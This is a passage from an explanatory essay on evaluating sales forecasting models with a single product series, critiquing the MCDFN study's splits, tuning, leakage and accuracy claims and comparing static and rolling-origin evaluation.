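# Evaluating sales forecasting models on one product: what a single series can show and how to generalise accuracy claims

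## What a single-product forecasting study claims

A sales forecast is an estimate of how many units of a product customers will buy over a future period. Retailers use forecasts to decide how much to order and when, and their suppliers use them to plan production and transport. Stock piles up if the estimate is too high and runs out if it is too low. For a long time, statisticians and economists did most forecasting, using fairly compact models. In recent years, researchers have increasingly used neural networks, which are flexible functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

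Many papers that propose a new network test it on the daily sales of one product, often about five years of them. The researchers fit the new network and a few competitors to the earlier part of the record and compare their errors on the later part. They then usually conclude that the new design forecasts demand better, without limiting the claim to the product, shop and months they tested. How far one product's sales can justify that conclusion depends on exactly what the researchers measured, which is easiest to see in a real case.

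### The parts of a forecast test

The sales of one product, usually in one store, recorded at regular intervals, make up a *series*. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, a tutorial for people who come to forecasting from machine learning, write a forecast from a series as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

Here $t$ is the *forecast origin*, the last date whose data the forecast may use, and $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ is the forecast for $h$ steps after it. $\mathcal{X}_t$ is everything the forecaster knows at the origin, meaning past sales and perhaps the calendar. The function $g$ is the model, and $\theta$ are its parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. The *horizon* is how far ahead of the origin the forecast reaches. If a shop manager forecasts sales for every day of April on the evening of 31 March, the origin is 31 March and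 the horizon is 30 days.

To set $\theta$, the modeller needs examples, which she gets by cutting the series into *windows*. Each window has a stretch of past days as input and the days right after it as the target. Starting a new window each day can give more than a thousand windows from a few years of daily sales. But neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand separate examples would.

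A flexible network can match the examples it was fitted to very closely and still forecast badly, so the modeller divides the series into three parts. She fits the models on the *training set*, chooses among settings such as network size on the *validation set*, and measures the final accuracy on the *test set*. The days in the test set should play no part in any earlier step.

Hewamalage and her co-authors distinguish *local* models, which are fitted to one series, from *global* models, which are fitted to many series together. Every network in the example below is local.

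### The MCDFN study

Jahin, Shahriar and Al Amin (2024), in *MCDFN*, propose a Multi-Channel Data Fusion Network (MCDFN) for forecasting demand in supply chains. They posted the paper as a preprint in May 2024 and revised it in 2025. They describe the source of the sales data as "a prominent Bangladeshi retailer". The accompanying data page, by Jahin and Shahriar (2024), in *Supply Chain Demand Forecasting Dataset of Bangladeshi Retailer*, lists two columns, a date and a quantity sold. The data cover one product over 1826 days, from 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2017. A comparison like this, of several models on one series, is a *single-series benchmark*.

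The authors expand the two columns into ten. To each day's sales they add a holiday marker and eight calendar signals: a sine and a cosine each for the day of the month, the month, the position in the week and the position in the year. The sines and cosines place December and January next to each other on a circle, whereas plain numbering would put them at opposite ends of a scale, as 12 and 1. The calendar matters for this product because its demand is low at the beginning and end of each year and peaks in the middle. The authors also rescale the inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed from the training days only, so that the fitting uses no information about later days.

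Each network takes 30 days of input, with ten numbers per day, and forecasts daily sales for the next 30 days all at once. The authors split the series by date, without shuffling, using the first 70% for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 10% for testing. The test days fall in the second half of 2017.

The study tests eight neural networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), listed in the results as FCN, passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function in between. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small set of weights at every position along the sequence, so it responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes the days in order and carries a running summary from each day to the next. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates, multipliers between 0 and 1 that control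 how much of the summary to keep. The "vanilla" LSTM has one layer, and the stacked LSTM has two, with the first feeding the second. The bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) processes the window both forwards and backwards. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar to the LSTM but has fewer gates. MCDFN runs a CNN, a BiLSTM, a bidirectional GRU and a two-layer LSTM side by side on the same input, and a final layer combines their outputs into the 30 forecasts.

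In this study, the "data fusion" in the name means combining four treatments of the same data. Jahin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could give each channel a different source.

The authors chose sizes and other settings with an automatic search, which tries many combinations and keeps the one with the lowest error on the validation set. They report 90 trials for MCDFN, 84 for the RNN, 16 for the GRU and only 6 for the vanilla LSTM. MCDFN's best setting came in the 16th of its 90 trials, but for the other models it isn't clear whether the figure counts all the trials or only those up to the best one. If the vanilla LSTM had only 6 trials in total, that was too few for a fair comparison, and its poor result below is weak evidence about vanilla LSTMs in general.

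The accuracy table includes no statistical forecasting methods. It omits exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past sales weighted toward recent days, and ARIMA, which regresses a series on its own recent values and errors. It also omits the simple method of repeating last week's sales. The only comparison with a simple forecast is a ratio called Theil's U, in a separate table.

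### The results

The study's main measures are averages over the test forecasts. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses, which gives large misses disproportionate weight. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss, in units of the product. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of a miss as a percentage of the shop's actual sales that day.

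| Network | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCDFN | 23.57 | 4.00 | 20.16% | 1,123,358 |
| RNN | 23.78 | 4.04 | 20.88% | 133,022 |
| GRU | 23.78 | 4.02 | 20.78% | 290,334 |
| BiLSTM | 24.41 | 4.06 | 20.45% | 657,438 |
| Stacked LSTM | 25.44 | 4.11 | 20.55% | 3,631,134 |
| MLP | 27.89 | 4.15 | 20.82% | 6,145 |
| CNN | 29.20 | 4.25 | 23.01% | 191,006 |
| Vanilla LSTM | 43.61 | 5.28 | 25.59% | 957,150 |

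MCDFN has the lowest error on all three measures, so "outperforms seven other networks" is a correct description of this table, but the size of its lead varies widely. Its average error is 4 units, or 20%, which suggests that the product sells very roughly 20 units a day. MCDFN's MSE is only 0.2 (less than 1%) lower than the plain RNN's, and it has more than eight times as many parameters. Its MAE is about 0.02 units a day lower than the GRU's. The vanilla LSTM's MSE, however, is 85% higher than MCDFN's.

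The MLP's parameter count suggests that it treats each day separately. A layer of 512 units that takes in ten numbers has 5,632 parameters, and a single output computed from those units adds 513, which gives exactly the 6,145 in the table. A network with that count forecasts a day's sales from the ten numbers for the one day 30 days earlier, and the other 29 days of the window have no influence on that forecast. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the paper doesn't discuss it. If it is right, a network given one day's sales and a calendar has an error within 0.15 units a day of that of a network 180 times its size. For this product, most of the accuracy seems to come from knowing the date and the rough level of sales. Elaborate processing of the past month adds a little, mainly by avoiding large misses, since the gap in MSE is wider than the gap in MAE.

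Jahin and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing parts of MCDFN to see what each contributes. Removing the BiLSTM branch raises the MSE from 23.57 to 23.72. Removing the stacked LSTM branch instead raises it to 24.80, the largest rise for any single branch. They take this as evidence that every component matters. However, the table also lists root mean squared errors, which should be the square roots of the MSEs, and these are correct for the full model but not for the cut-down versions. Without the BiLSTM branch, for example, the root is 4.87, but the table gives 5.13. Averaging over several runs can't explain the difference, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. These inconsistencies make it hard to rely much on differences of one or two tenths in the same table.

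### What the authors conclude

In their conclusion, Jahin and colleagues credit the combination of CNN, LSTM and GRU with "superior forecasting performance compared to existing models". They add that, based on t-tests, MCDFN beats the other networks by a statistically significant margin. These claims, at least, concern things they measured.

The discussion goes further, claiming that MCDFN "outperforms traditional time series and linear models", that it significantly improves inventory performance, and that the results confirm the importance of macroeconomic factors. It is hard to find support for any of these claims in the experiment. The accuracy table contains no traditional or linear model. The data consist of dates and quantities, without the stock levels or costs needed to calculate inventory performance. The ten inputs are sales, holidays and calendar signals, and the paper later lists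 macroeconomic indicators among possible additions for future research.

They also recommend MCDFN as a "plug-and-play predictive module" for the planning software that large companies run, such as SAP and Oracle. A company that adds a module to such a system will want forecasts for its whole catalogue, which might contain tens of thousands of products and not include the one tested.

The paper states four limitations. MCDFN needs more computation than traditional models, it is sensitive to noisy or incomplete data, and its workings remain hard to follow even with the explanatory tools the authors apply. The fourth and most important is that the study covers "a single product family and a retail shop", which may introduce biases from the shop's location and customers. The authors say it remains difficult to generalise beyond the original setting without access to varied datasets, but they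 don't seem to have taken much account of this when writing about plug-and-play modules. They propose to look for such datasets, compare MCDFN with general-purpose forecasting networks such as Amazon's DeepAR, and try it in healthcare and finance.

(There is some confusion over what the series is. The data section describes the sales of one specific product, while the discussion speaks of demand "at an aggregate product family level". The difference matters, because the total for a family of products is usually smoother and easier to forecast than a single item.)

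The MCDFN paper cites a study of a fashion retailer in Singapore with a MAPE of 5.9% and one of a Turkish retail chain with a MAPE of 24.7%. MCDFN's own MAPE is 20.16%, but this doesn't show that its accuracy falls between the other two, because the percentages come from different goods, sold in different quantities over different periods. How good an error is depends on how much sales vary, so 25% may be excellent for a product with erratic sales and 6% may be poor for one that sells the same amount every day. The paper calls direct comparison with existing studies challenging because other researchers haven't combined the same techniques, but the more basic obstacle is that they were forecasting sales of different products.

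### Three claims that one error figure may support

Suppose someone quotes the figure of 23.57 in a meeting. It could be there to support any of three claims, and they differ in scope:

- The *record claim*: this model had this error on these days.
- The *same-product claim*: it will do as well on this product later.
- The *cross-product claim*: the method is better than the alternatives on other products.

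People pass from one to another without noticing, partly because the same sentence ("MCDFN forecasts demand more accurately") can express all three.

The record claim requires only that the test days played no part in fitting the model or choosing its settings, that the formula is the right one and that the sums are correct. Anyone with the data and the code can check it. It involves no assumption about the future, so nothing that happened in the shop in 2018 could make it false. It can also compare models, for example by stating that MCDFN had a lower MSE on these days than seven other networks. The main results table gives no reason to doubt that comparison.

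To make the same-product claim, we also need some reason to think that later days will resemble the test days. The obvious worry is that demand for the product peaks in the middle of the year and then falls, and the test days come from the second half of 2017, when demand was falling. The test figures therefore don't show how well the networks forecast the climb from January to June. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that errors from one period may reflect patterns peculiar to it and may not carry over to other phases of business, such as Christmas or the holidays. They add that if the level of sales shifts abruptly after the data end, no way of dividing the existing data will reveal how large the errors will be. A rival shop opening across the street could cause such a shift.

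Results from several periods would help, and the MCDFN paper provides some by reporting errors on the validation set as well as the test set. MCDFN has the lowest MSE on the validation set too, at 22.94, but the order behind it changes. The BiLSTM is second on the validation days and fourth on the test days, while the RNN goes from fifth to second. By MAE, the stacked LSTM comes first on the validation days and MCDFN third, though only a few thousandths of a unit separate them. The validation errors are weaker evidence because the authors also used those days to choose the settings. Still, with the same product, shop and networks, a change of period was enough to reorder the models that were close together. The vanilla LSTM, which trails the others by a large gap, is last in both periods.

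The same-product claim is also ambiguous about what "it" refers to. In a 2023 blog post, the forecasting researcher Rob J. Hyndman asked whether a training/test split is used to choose a specific model or a model class. In the MCDFN study, the specific model is a network with 1,123,358 fixed numbers, fitted to sales that end in the middle of 2016. By 2018 retailers would have a year and a half of newer sales, and few would want to use the network without refitting it. The claim they care about is that the recipe (this architecture, with these inputs and this search for settings) will give a good forecast when someone repeats it on new data. Fitting a network normally starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe can end with somewhat different errors. A single run can fully support the record claim, but it can't show how large that variation is compared with the 0.2 gap in MSE.

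With the cross-product claim the fitted network drops out altogether. Its weights come from one product's history and its inputs are scaled to that product's average sales, so the recipe is all that another retailer could take over. It helps to write the claim down. Let $L_A(i)$ be the error that method $A$ would have on product $i$ in the long run, and $L_B(i)$ the error of method $B$, and let

$$d(i) = L_A(i) - L_B(i)$$

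When $d(i)$ is negative, $A$ is better on product $i$. A study of one product estimates $d(1)$. The cross-product claim is about $d(2)$, $d(3)$ and so on, perhaps their average over some range of products or the share of them that are negative.

Suppose the Bangladeshi retailer continued the experiment for twenty more years, so that we knew $d(1)$ to three decimal places. We would have strong evidence for the same-product claim, but we would still have only one product on which to base the cross-product claim. However long that product's series, we couldn't use it to tell whether $d(i)$ is much the same for every product or positive for only half of them. Unlike the other two claims, the cross-product claim needs results on other products, chosen in a way that doesn't favour the method.

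The MCDFN paper gives only weak evidence that its architecture would help on other products, because the only sign that combining networks helps comes from the ablation study, which used the same product. Still, nothing in the architecture is specific to one product, and combining networks that pick up different kinds of pattern ought to help on any series that contains those patterns. I think most forecasters would consider this a sensible hypothesis and a good reason to try the method on more products. But on a product with a short or noisy history, MCDFN could lose its lead of less than 1% and fall behind, because a network with a million parameters has more to fit than one with 133,000.

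How much these limitations matter depends on who will use the model. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advises testing methods in the situations in which people will use them, against reasonable alternatives and with a large sample of forecast errors. A shopkeeper who wants to forecast only this product can ignore other products, but she still needs a test that covers the first half of the year and includes a few simple methods. A software company that wants to ship MCDFN to its customers also needs tests on other products, because half a year of daily forecasts gives it a large sample of errors from only one product.

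## How training, validation and test splits change the reported accuracy

The error researchers report for a forecasting model depends on which days they hold back for testing as well as on the model. A test on autumn sales measures something different from a test on spring sales. The error also depends on how long before the test the training data end, and on how often the researchers looked at held-back days while choosing settings. The MCDFN study splits its data 70/20/10 in date order, a common division that yields less testing than the percentages suggest.

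### What 70/20/10 means for 1826 days

Splitting the 1826 days 70/20/10 gives 1278 days for training, 365 for validation and 183 for testing. Training runs from 1 January 2013 to 1 July 2016, validation from 2 July 2016 to 1 July 2017, and testing from 2 July to 31 December 2017. Jahin and colleagues give only the percentages, so rounding could shift these dates by a day.

Each window takes up 60 days, 30 as input and 30 as target. The paper describes dividing the series before cutting the windows, so each window probably stays inside its own part. In that case, the sales of 2 to 31 July 2017 can serve only as input, and the networks' first test forecast starts on 1 August, which leaves 153 target days. If a new window starts each day, the 183-day test period holds 183 − 60 + 1 = 124 windows. Together, the 124 forecasts cover only about five months of sales, in which at most five 30-day targets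 fit without overlapping.

The overlap also gives some days far more influence than others. 1 August falls in the target of one window, 25 December in seven, and each day from 30 August to 2 December in thirty, so an average over all the windows mostly reflects the autumn.

The validation windows have the same gap as the test windows, because their targets run from 1 August 2016 to 1 July 2017. Neither set includes a target day from 2 to 31 July, which is at or near the product's mid-year peak. Letting the first test windows take their input from June would have made it possible to score forecasts for July 2017. This would have been fair, since a forecaster on 1 July would know June's sales, and it would have given 154 windows, 183 target days and six non-overlapping targets.

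Other common percentages move the borders to quite different seasons:

| Split | Training ends | Validation | Test | Separate 30-day test targets | Age of training data on the last test day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 1 July 2016 | July 2016 to 1 July 2017 | July to December 2017 | 5 | 18 months |
| 60/20/20 | 1 January 2016 | the rest of 2016 | all of 2017 | 11 | 24 months |
| 80/10/10 | 31 December 2016 | January to 1 July 2017 | July to December 2017 | 5 | 12 months |

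With 60/20/20, the test covers a calendar year, apart from the 30 days in January that the first window needs as input, so it includes both the climb to the peak and the decline. But the networks lose half a year of training data and have only three complete years to learn the yearly pattern from. With 80/10/10, the test days stay the same and the networks gain half a year of training data. But the validation data used to choose settings would then cover the first half of 2017, when demand rises, while the test data covers the second half, when it falls. The test error could go up or down. Since MCDFN's lead over the plain RNN is less than 1%, any of these changes might put another network first, and the paper reports only one split.

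They also don't mention refitting the networks on the validation year before the test. Some software does this routinely. The open-source statistical application described in *4Cast Lab* (2026), for example, fits the final model on the whole period before the test set once validation is over. For the Bangladeshi product, refitting would move the end of training from July 2016 to July 2017 without using any test data. Without it, the newest sales used to train the networks are 13 months old at the first test target and 18 months old at the last. A retailer would refit on the extra year, so the published errors may be somewhat higher than the same methods would give in practice.

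### Tuning and the validation score

Researchers compare many settings on the same validation set, which makes the best score optimistic. Every validation error is partly a matter of luck, since a setting may happen to suit the oddities of that particular year. When researchers keep the setting with the lowest error, they favour settings that were lucky as well as settings that were good, and the luck doesn't carry over to new days. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) gives the size of the effect for $N$ settings whose scores each have a standard deviation $\varsigma$ from luck alone. The winner's score is flattered by up to about

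$$\varsigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

On average, luck improves the best validation score by at most 1.9 standard deviations when choosing among 6 settings, 2.4 among 16 and 3.0 among 90. If the settings are equally good and their luck is independent and normally distributed, the average is nearer 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5. Suppose 90 such settings all have a true MSE of 24, and luck has a standard deviation of about 1. The best of them will score about 21.5 on the validation set, but its expected MSE on new data is still 24.

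In practice, all settings are scored on the same days, so their luck is not independent. A strange month tends to raise or lower their errors together, which does not affect which one is chosen. Only the luck that differs between settings inflates the chosen setting's score, and this part may be small for similar networks.

The amount of validation data also matters. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the bias for $M$ candidates as roughly $\sigma_{\text{val}}\sqrt{(2\ln M)/T_{\text{eff}}}$, where $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of validation windows. The validation year in the MCDFN study holds 306 windows but only eleven non-overlapping 30-day targets. Using 306 instead of 11 in the formula underestimates the bias by a factor of about five.

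We can look for signs of this in the study's tuning record. For each network, the table shows the number of trials, the dropout rate and the rise in MSE from the validation days to the test days. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training data.

| Network | Trials | Dropout | Rise in MSE from validation to test |
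|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla LSTM | 6 | none described | 9% |
| GRU | 16 | 0.4 | 2% |
| MLP | 54 | 0 | 11% |
| Stacked LSTM | 58 | 0 | 10% |
| RNN | 84 | 0.1 | 2% |
| CNN | 85 | none described | 12% |
| MCDFN | 90 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3% |
| BiLSTM | not given | 0.2 | 6% |

All eight networks do worse on the test days by this measure, as expected if tuning had made the validation scores look too good. But the increase in error doesn't follow the number of tuning trials. MCDFN and the RNN had 90 and 84 trials, and their errors rise by only 2 or 3%, while the vanilla LSTM had 6 trials and its error rises by 9%. The formula also requires the total number of trials, which is certain only for MCDFN.

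Higher daily sales in the test period could also explain the rise in MSE. They would tend to make errors larger in units but smaller as a percentage, and MAPE is lower on the test days than on the validation days for seven of the eight networks. Sales were quite likely higher in the test period, because it leaves out the slow months at the start of the year, which the validation year includes. With different seasons in the two sets, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise in MSE comes from choosing settings that happened to suit the validation data.

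Dropout matches the pattern better than the number of trials does. The four networks with dropout rise by 2 to 6%, and the four without it by 9 to 12%. Perhaps networks that have memorised more of their training data go out of date faster. Eight networks on one series can't establish that, but the difference is a reason to look at what was done to prevent memorising.

Jahin and colleagues used early stopping as one of their guards against overfitting, but it could not have worked with their settings. Early stopping ends a training run when a measure of error has not improved for a set number of epochs (passes through the training windows). They set this number, called the patience, to 100 epochs in runs of 50, so every run would finish before the rule could act. They also describe the rule as monitoring training metrics, which usually keep improving while a network memorises its training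 data. The usual method is to monitor validation error, with a patience much shorter than the run. Jahin and colleagues report that the training and validation losses of their own network, MCDFN, both levelled off, so the lack of working early stopping may have done it little harm.

The search used Hyperband, which trains many settings briefly, drops the weakest and trains the rest for longer. Each setting trained for at most 10 epochs, whereas the final networks trained for 50. The RNN's best validation MSE barely changed, from 23.37 in the search to 23.30 after full training, but the stacked LSTM's fell from 28.17 to 23.20. Because the stacked LSTM improved so much after the tenth epoch, it might have done better still with a setting that the search discarded for improving too slowly.

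*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews evidence that tuning often overfits to the validation score on datasets of 1,000 observations or fewer. The problem seems less severe in regression, which includes forecasting quantities, than in some other tasks, and larger validation sets reduce it. The Bangladeshi series has five years of daily data, which is more than 1,000 observations, but neighbouring days resemble each other, so it holds less information than its length suggests.

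Tuning on the test set is a more serious fault and apparently a common one. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) reports that several earlier forecasting papers "peeked" at the test set to choose settings. The paper did the same in some of its own experiments to choose the input length, then repeated the comparison with a validation set. There is no sign that Jahin and colleagues did this. Still, a test set stops giving an unbiased estimate of accuracy once someone changes the model in response to its score, and published trial counts don't include changes that researchers make by hand.

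### Leakage

Leakage occurs when someone fits or chooses a model using information that would not be available at the forecast origin. This is easy to do by accident with a time series.

The crudest way to inflate the reported accuracy is to shuffle the windows before splitting them. The full series of 1826 days gives 1767 windows of 60 days, and a window that starts on 2 March shares 59 of its days with the one that starts on 1 March. If 70% of the windows are randomly assigned to training, there is a 91% chance that the training set includes at least one of a test window's two nearest neighbours. The network can then score well by memorising that neighbour. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, lists overlapping windows among the causes of what it calls temporal leakage. It gives a collapse in performance after switching to a split by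 date as a warning sign.

A split by date can also leak a little if the researchers cut the windows before dividing the data. Dividing the 1767 windows 70/20/10 in order would make 29 days serve as targets in both training and validation. Sharing input days is harmless, because a forecaster would already know past sales, but sharing targets lets the network train on some of the validation answers. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) measured the effect by training an LSTM on 1,462 days of temperature records and comparing the root mean squared errors when the windows were cut before and after the division. With a single division by date, cutting too early typically made the error look less than 5% lower. With ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each of ten blocks in turn after training on the other nine, the apparent gain reached 20.5%, from an error of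 2.89 down to 2.30. Most of the ten blocks have training data on both sides, so there are many more borders where windows can overlap. The study covers only one temperature series and one kind of network, but the mechanism is general.

Data preparation can also leak information from the forecast period. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against scaling, smoothing or decomposing the whole series before splitting it. Smoothing is probably more dangerous in practice than scaling. A seven-day average centred on a Monday includes sales up to Thursday, so if that Monday is the last day of input, the input contains information about the first three days the network is supposed to forecast. Scaling with the mean and standard deviation of the whole series leaks only those two numbers, though they can matter if sales have grown a lot.

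The MCDFN study correctly scaled its data with statistics from the training days only. Computing its calendar signals over the whole series was also safe, because they depend only on the date. *4Cast Lab* likewise allows encoding before the split if it estimates nothing from the data, but takes scaling from the training rows and recalculates it in each round of validation.

Hewamalage and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which the data become available later than assumed in the test. A model might forecast tomorrow's sales from today's total, which isn't complete until the shop closes. If the person who places the orders goes home at five, before closing, she can't use the forecast until the next morning, and by then it is a same-day forecast.

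Leakage and tuning also make each other worse. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* points out that a search for the lowest error will tend to pick the setting that benefits most from the leak.

Random cross-validation can still be appropriate for some time series. It uses every day for both training and testing, which helps when data are scarce. Hewamalage and colleagues accept it for models that forecast only from a fixed number of past values, provided that the series behaves similarly throughout and the model's errors show no pattern from one day to the next. For longer series, which would normally include five years of seasonal daily sales, they prefer to preserve time order.

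### Rolling-origin evaluation

The static split asks how a model would have done if someone had fitted it once and never again. Most retailers want to know how a forecasting routine would do if they kept it up, with new sales coming in every day. Rolling-origin evaluation imitates that routine. On the Bangladeshi series it could go like this:

1. Take 31 December 2016 as the first origin, which leaves four full years of history.
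2. Scale the data, choose the settings and fit every model, using only sales up to that date.
3. Forecast the next 30 days, 1 to 30 January 2017, and record the errors for each number of days ahead.
4. Move the origin forward 30 days, add the sales of those days to the history, and repeat from step 2.
5. Stop when fewer than 30 days remain, and average the errors over all origins.

This gives 12 origins and 12 non-overlapping targets, covering 1 January to 26 December 2017. Moving the origin one day at a time instead gives 336 overlapping targets.

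The MCDFN test already has one feature of this procedure, since each of its 124 windows has its own origin and takes in the latest 30 days of sales. The weights, however, stay as they were in 2016. In the terms used by Hewamalage and colleagues, the test *updates* the model by giving it new inputs but does not *recalibrate* it, which would mean fitting it again.

Researchers have to decide how much history to keep at each step. With an *expanding window* they keep everything, so the training data grow from four years to nearly five in the example. With a *fixed window* they drop the oldest days as they add new ones. An expanding window suits short series like this one, because a fixed window of two years would contain only two yearly peaks. A fixed window makes more sense when customers' habits have changed and old sales make the forecasts less accurate. Researchers can also start with an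 expanding window and fix its length once they have enough history.

Forecasters also have to decide how often to refit their models. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on two large retail sales datasets, one with 28,298 daily series from Walmart. For the daily series, he refitted the models at intervals from 7 to 364 days. He used a full-year test period so that no single season would determine the result. For most models, forecast error barely changed, and even without refitting it grew by less than 5%. Refitting monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, although the reduction was smaller for neural networks on the daily data. Forecasts of the range in which sales would fall worsened slightly more with infrequent refitting.

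Zanotti fitted these global models to thousands of series with fairly stable demand and kept their settings fixed throughout. A local network trained on one product's history might lose accuracy faster as its training data ages. Still, his results suggest that a static split needn't distort a model's error much. It could still distort the ranking, because a change of 2 or 3%, though harmless to a shopkeeper's ordering, is several times larger than MCDFN's lead over the RNN.

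The strongest argument for rolling-origin evaluation is that it tests the whole forecasting procedure, since each refit repeats that procedure on slightly different data. With a static split, a single unlucky fit affects every test forecast. Rolling-origin evaluation also gives errors for different times of year, which show whether a model is consistently better or has a good average because of one month.

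The most familiar drawback of refitting at every origin is the computing time. Jahin and colleagues list training times of about 35 seconds for MCDFN and 80 seconds for all eight networks together. If these figures are for complete runs, refitting everything at 12 origins would take about 16 minutes. Repeating MCDFN's 90-trial search at every origin would mean 1,080 short runs, or very roughly two hours. This is practical for one product but not for tens of thousands.

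*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) reduces the computation needed for tuning by running each candidate setting through the whole series once and storing its forecasts. At each origin, it uses the candidate with the lowest average error over its last 48 forecasts whose outcomes were already known, so every choice still relies only on the past. This avoids the 48 refits per candidate that the tuning procedure would nominally require at every origin.

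The fixed length of the history is a harder problem. Starting the forecast origins at the end of 2014 would give three years of testing on the Bangladeshi series, but the first models would have only two years of training data and might do badly for that reason alone, especially the largest networks. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* treats this as a general trade-off between having enough training data, covering enough test data and preserving time order. Rolling-origin code is also harder to check for leakage, because test days legitimately become training days at the next step and a one-day error is easy to miss.

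### A finding at one station, tested at 790

The choice of procedure matters mainly if it changes which model is most accurate. Two air pollution studies from 2026, which went from one series to several hundred, provide good evidence on this. Both forecast daily PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, one to seven days ahead.

García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, used 2,350 daily values from one monitoring station in Elche, Spain. They compared three methods. Persistence repeats the last known value. SARIMA is ARIMA with added seasonal terms. XGBoost builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The authors measured skill as

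$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of persistence}}$$

so a positive value means that a model beats persistence.

With a static split, where XGBoost was trained on 2017 to 2022 and tested on 2023, its skill was 0.23 to 0.30 at every horizon. With monthly refits over 2020 to 2023, its skill one day ahead fell to −0.19, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of 47 monthly rounds. It clearly beat persistence only at horizons of five days or more. SARIMA had positive skill throughout and beat XGBoost at all seven horizons.

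The authors call this a reversal of the ranking, which slightly overstates their evidence. They report no static result for SARIMA, so the reversal is only between XGBoost and persistence at short horizons. The two tests also cover different years. The rolling test includes the pandemic, and its early rounds train on much less data, with many days missing from 2017. The change of test days could have produced some or all of the reversal. The authors say their results hold for one station and may not carry over to others.

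Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, tested whether such changes are common. They took 425 background stations in Europe and 365 stations in the United States, all with at least five years of data, and ran the same three kinds of model under both procedures. Both procedures scored forecasts for the same days, from monthly origins in the last two years of each series. They counted a change of winner when a different model came first at four or more of the seven horizons.

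To judge whether a rate is large, they also needed to know how often the winner changes when the procedure stays the same. So they moved the end of the static training period by one or three months and, separately, shifted the rolling refits by fifteen days, again scoring the same days.

| What changed | Europe, 3 models | US, 3 models | Europe, 9 models | US, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling origin | 35.3% | 31.5% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
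| End of training, within the static split | 0.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 16.2% |
| Date of refitting, within rolling origin | 4.9% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 27.4% |

With three models, switching procedures changed the winner at about a third of stations, far more often than the small adjustments did. The rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 22 to 48% for Europe. When Monahan and da Silva applied the frozen procedure to stations they had held back, the rate was 20% at 271 further background stations and 23% at 520 traffic and industrial ones. With nine models, switching procedures changed the winner at most stations. Even moving the refits by two weeks changed it at about a quarter of stations, presumably because more models were close to first place.

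The long gap between training and testing explains little of the difference between the static and rolling results. In the main static split, training ended almost two years before the test began, while the rolling models were always trained on recent data. Monahan and da Silva repeated the European analysis with training right up to the test period. Their measure of how far the whole ranking moves, which is 0 for an identical order and 2 for a complete reversal, fell only from 0.80 to 0.77.

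In a version of the check that they later rejected, shifting the refitting dates also changed which days they scored. The rankings moved by 0.72, almost as much as when they switched procedures. When they kept the scored days the same, the rankings moved by only 0.23. Changing the test days can evidently reorder models by itself. This strengthens the doubt about the two tests in Elche and applies directly to the choice between 70/20/10 and 60/20/20.

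The Elche result has not held up well. Using a fuller record from the same station, Monahan and da Silva found that XGBoost had a skill of +0.13 one day ahead under rolling refits, where García Crespi and colleagues had found −0.19. The skill fell to −0.15 when they applied a stricter filter, similar to the original, that removed more days. Under the procedure they used for all the other stations, Elche was among the most stable tenth in Europe, and the best model there did not change at any horizon. A switch from XGBoost to persistence, as in the first study, occurred at under 1% of the European stations. García Crespi and colleagues were right that the procedure can determine which model comes out best, but the reversal they reported seems to have depended on which days were missing.

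Unlike sales, particle levels aren't affected by promotions or empty shelves, and neither study included a neural network like those in the MCDFN comparison. We therefore can't use the rates in the table to estimate the chance that MCDFN would lose first place under rolling-origin evaluation, but they do give a reason to take the possibility seriously. Rankings in the PM10 data changed most at stations where the models were close, and three networks at the top of the MCDFN table are within 1% of each other. The sales series is public, so anyone with the code could check this by running the 12 origins of 2017.

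## Error measures, baselines and random variation in daily sales

Testing a forecasting model produces an error for each forecast, and researchers summarise these errors in one or two measures before they compare models. The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. Even a well-chosen measure is hard to interpret without the error of a simple forecast for comparison.

### Six common measures

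Let $y_t$ be the sales on day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast for that day and $n$ the number of forecasts. Four of the usual measures use only these:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |y_t-\hat{y}_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{y_t} \qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{200\,|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{y_t+\hat{y}_t}$$

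The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE. The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the sales and the forecast.

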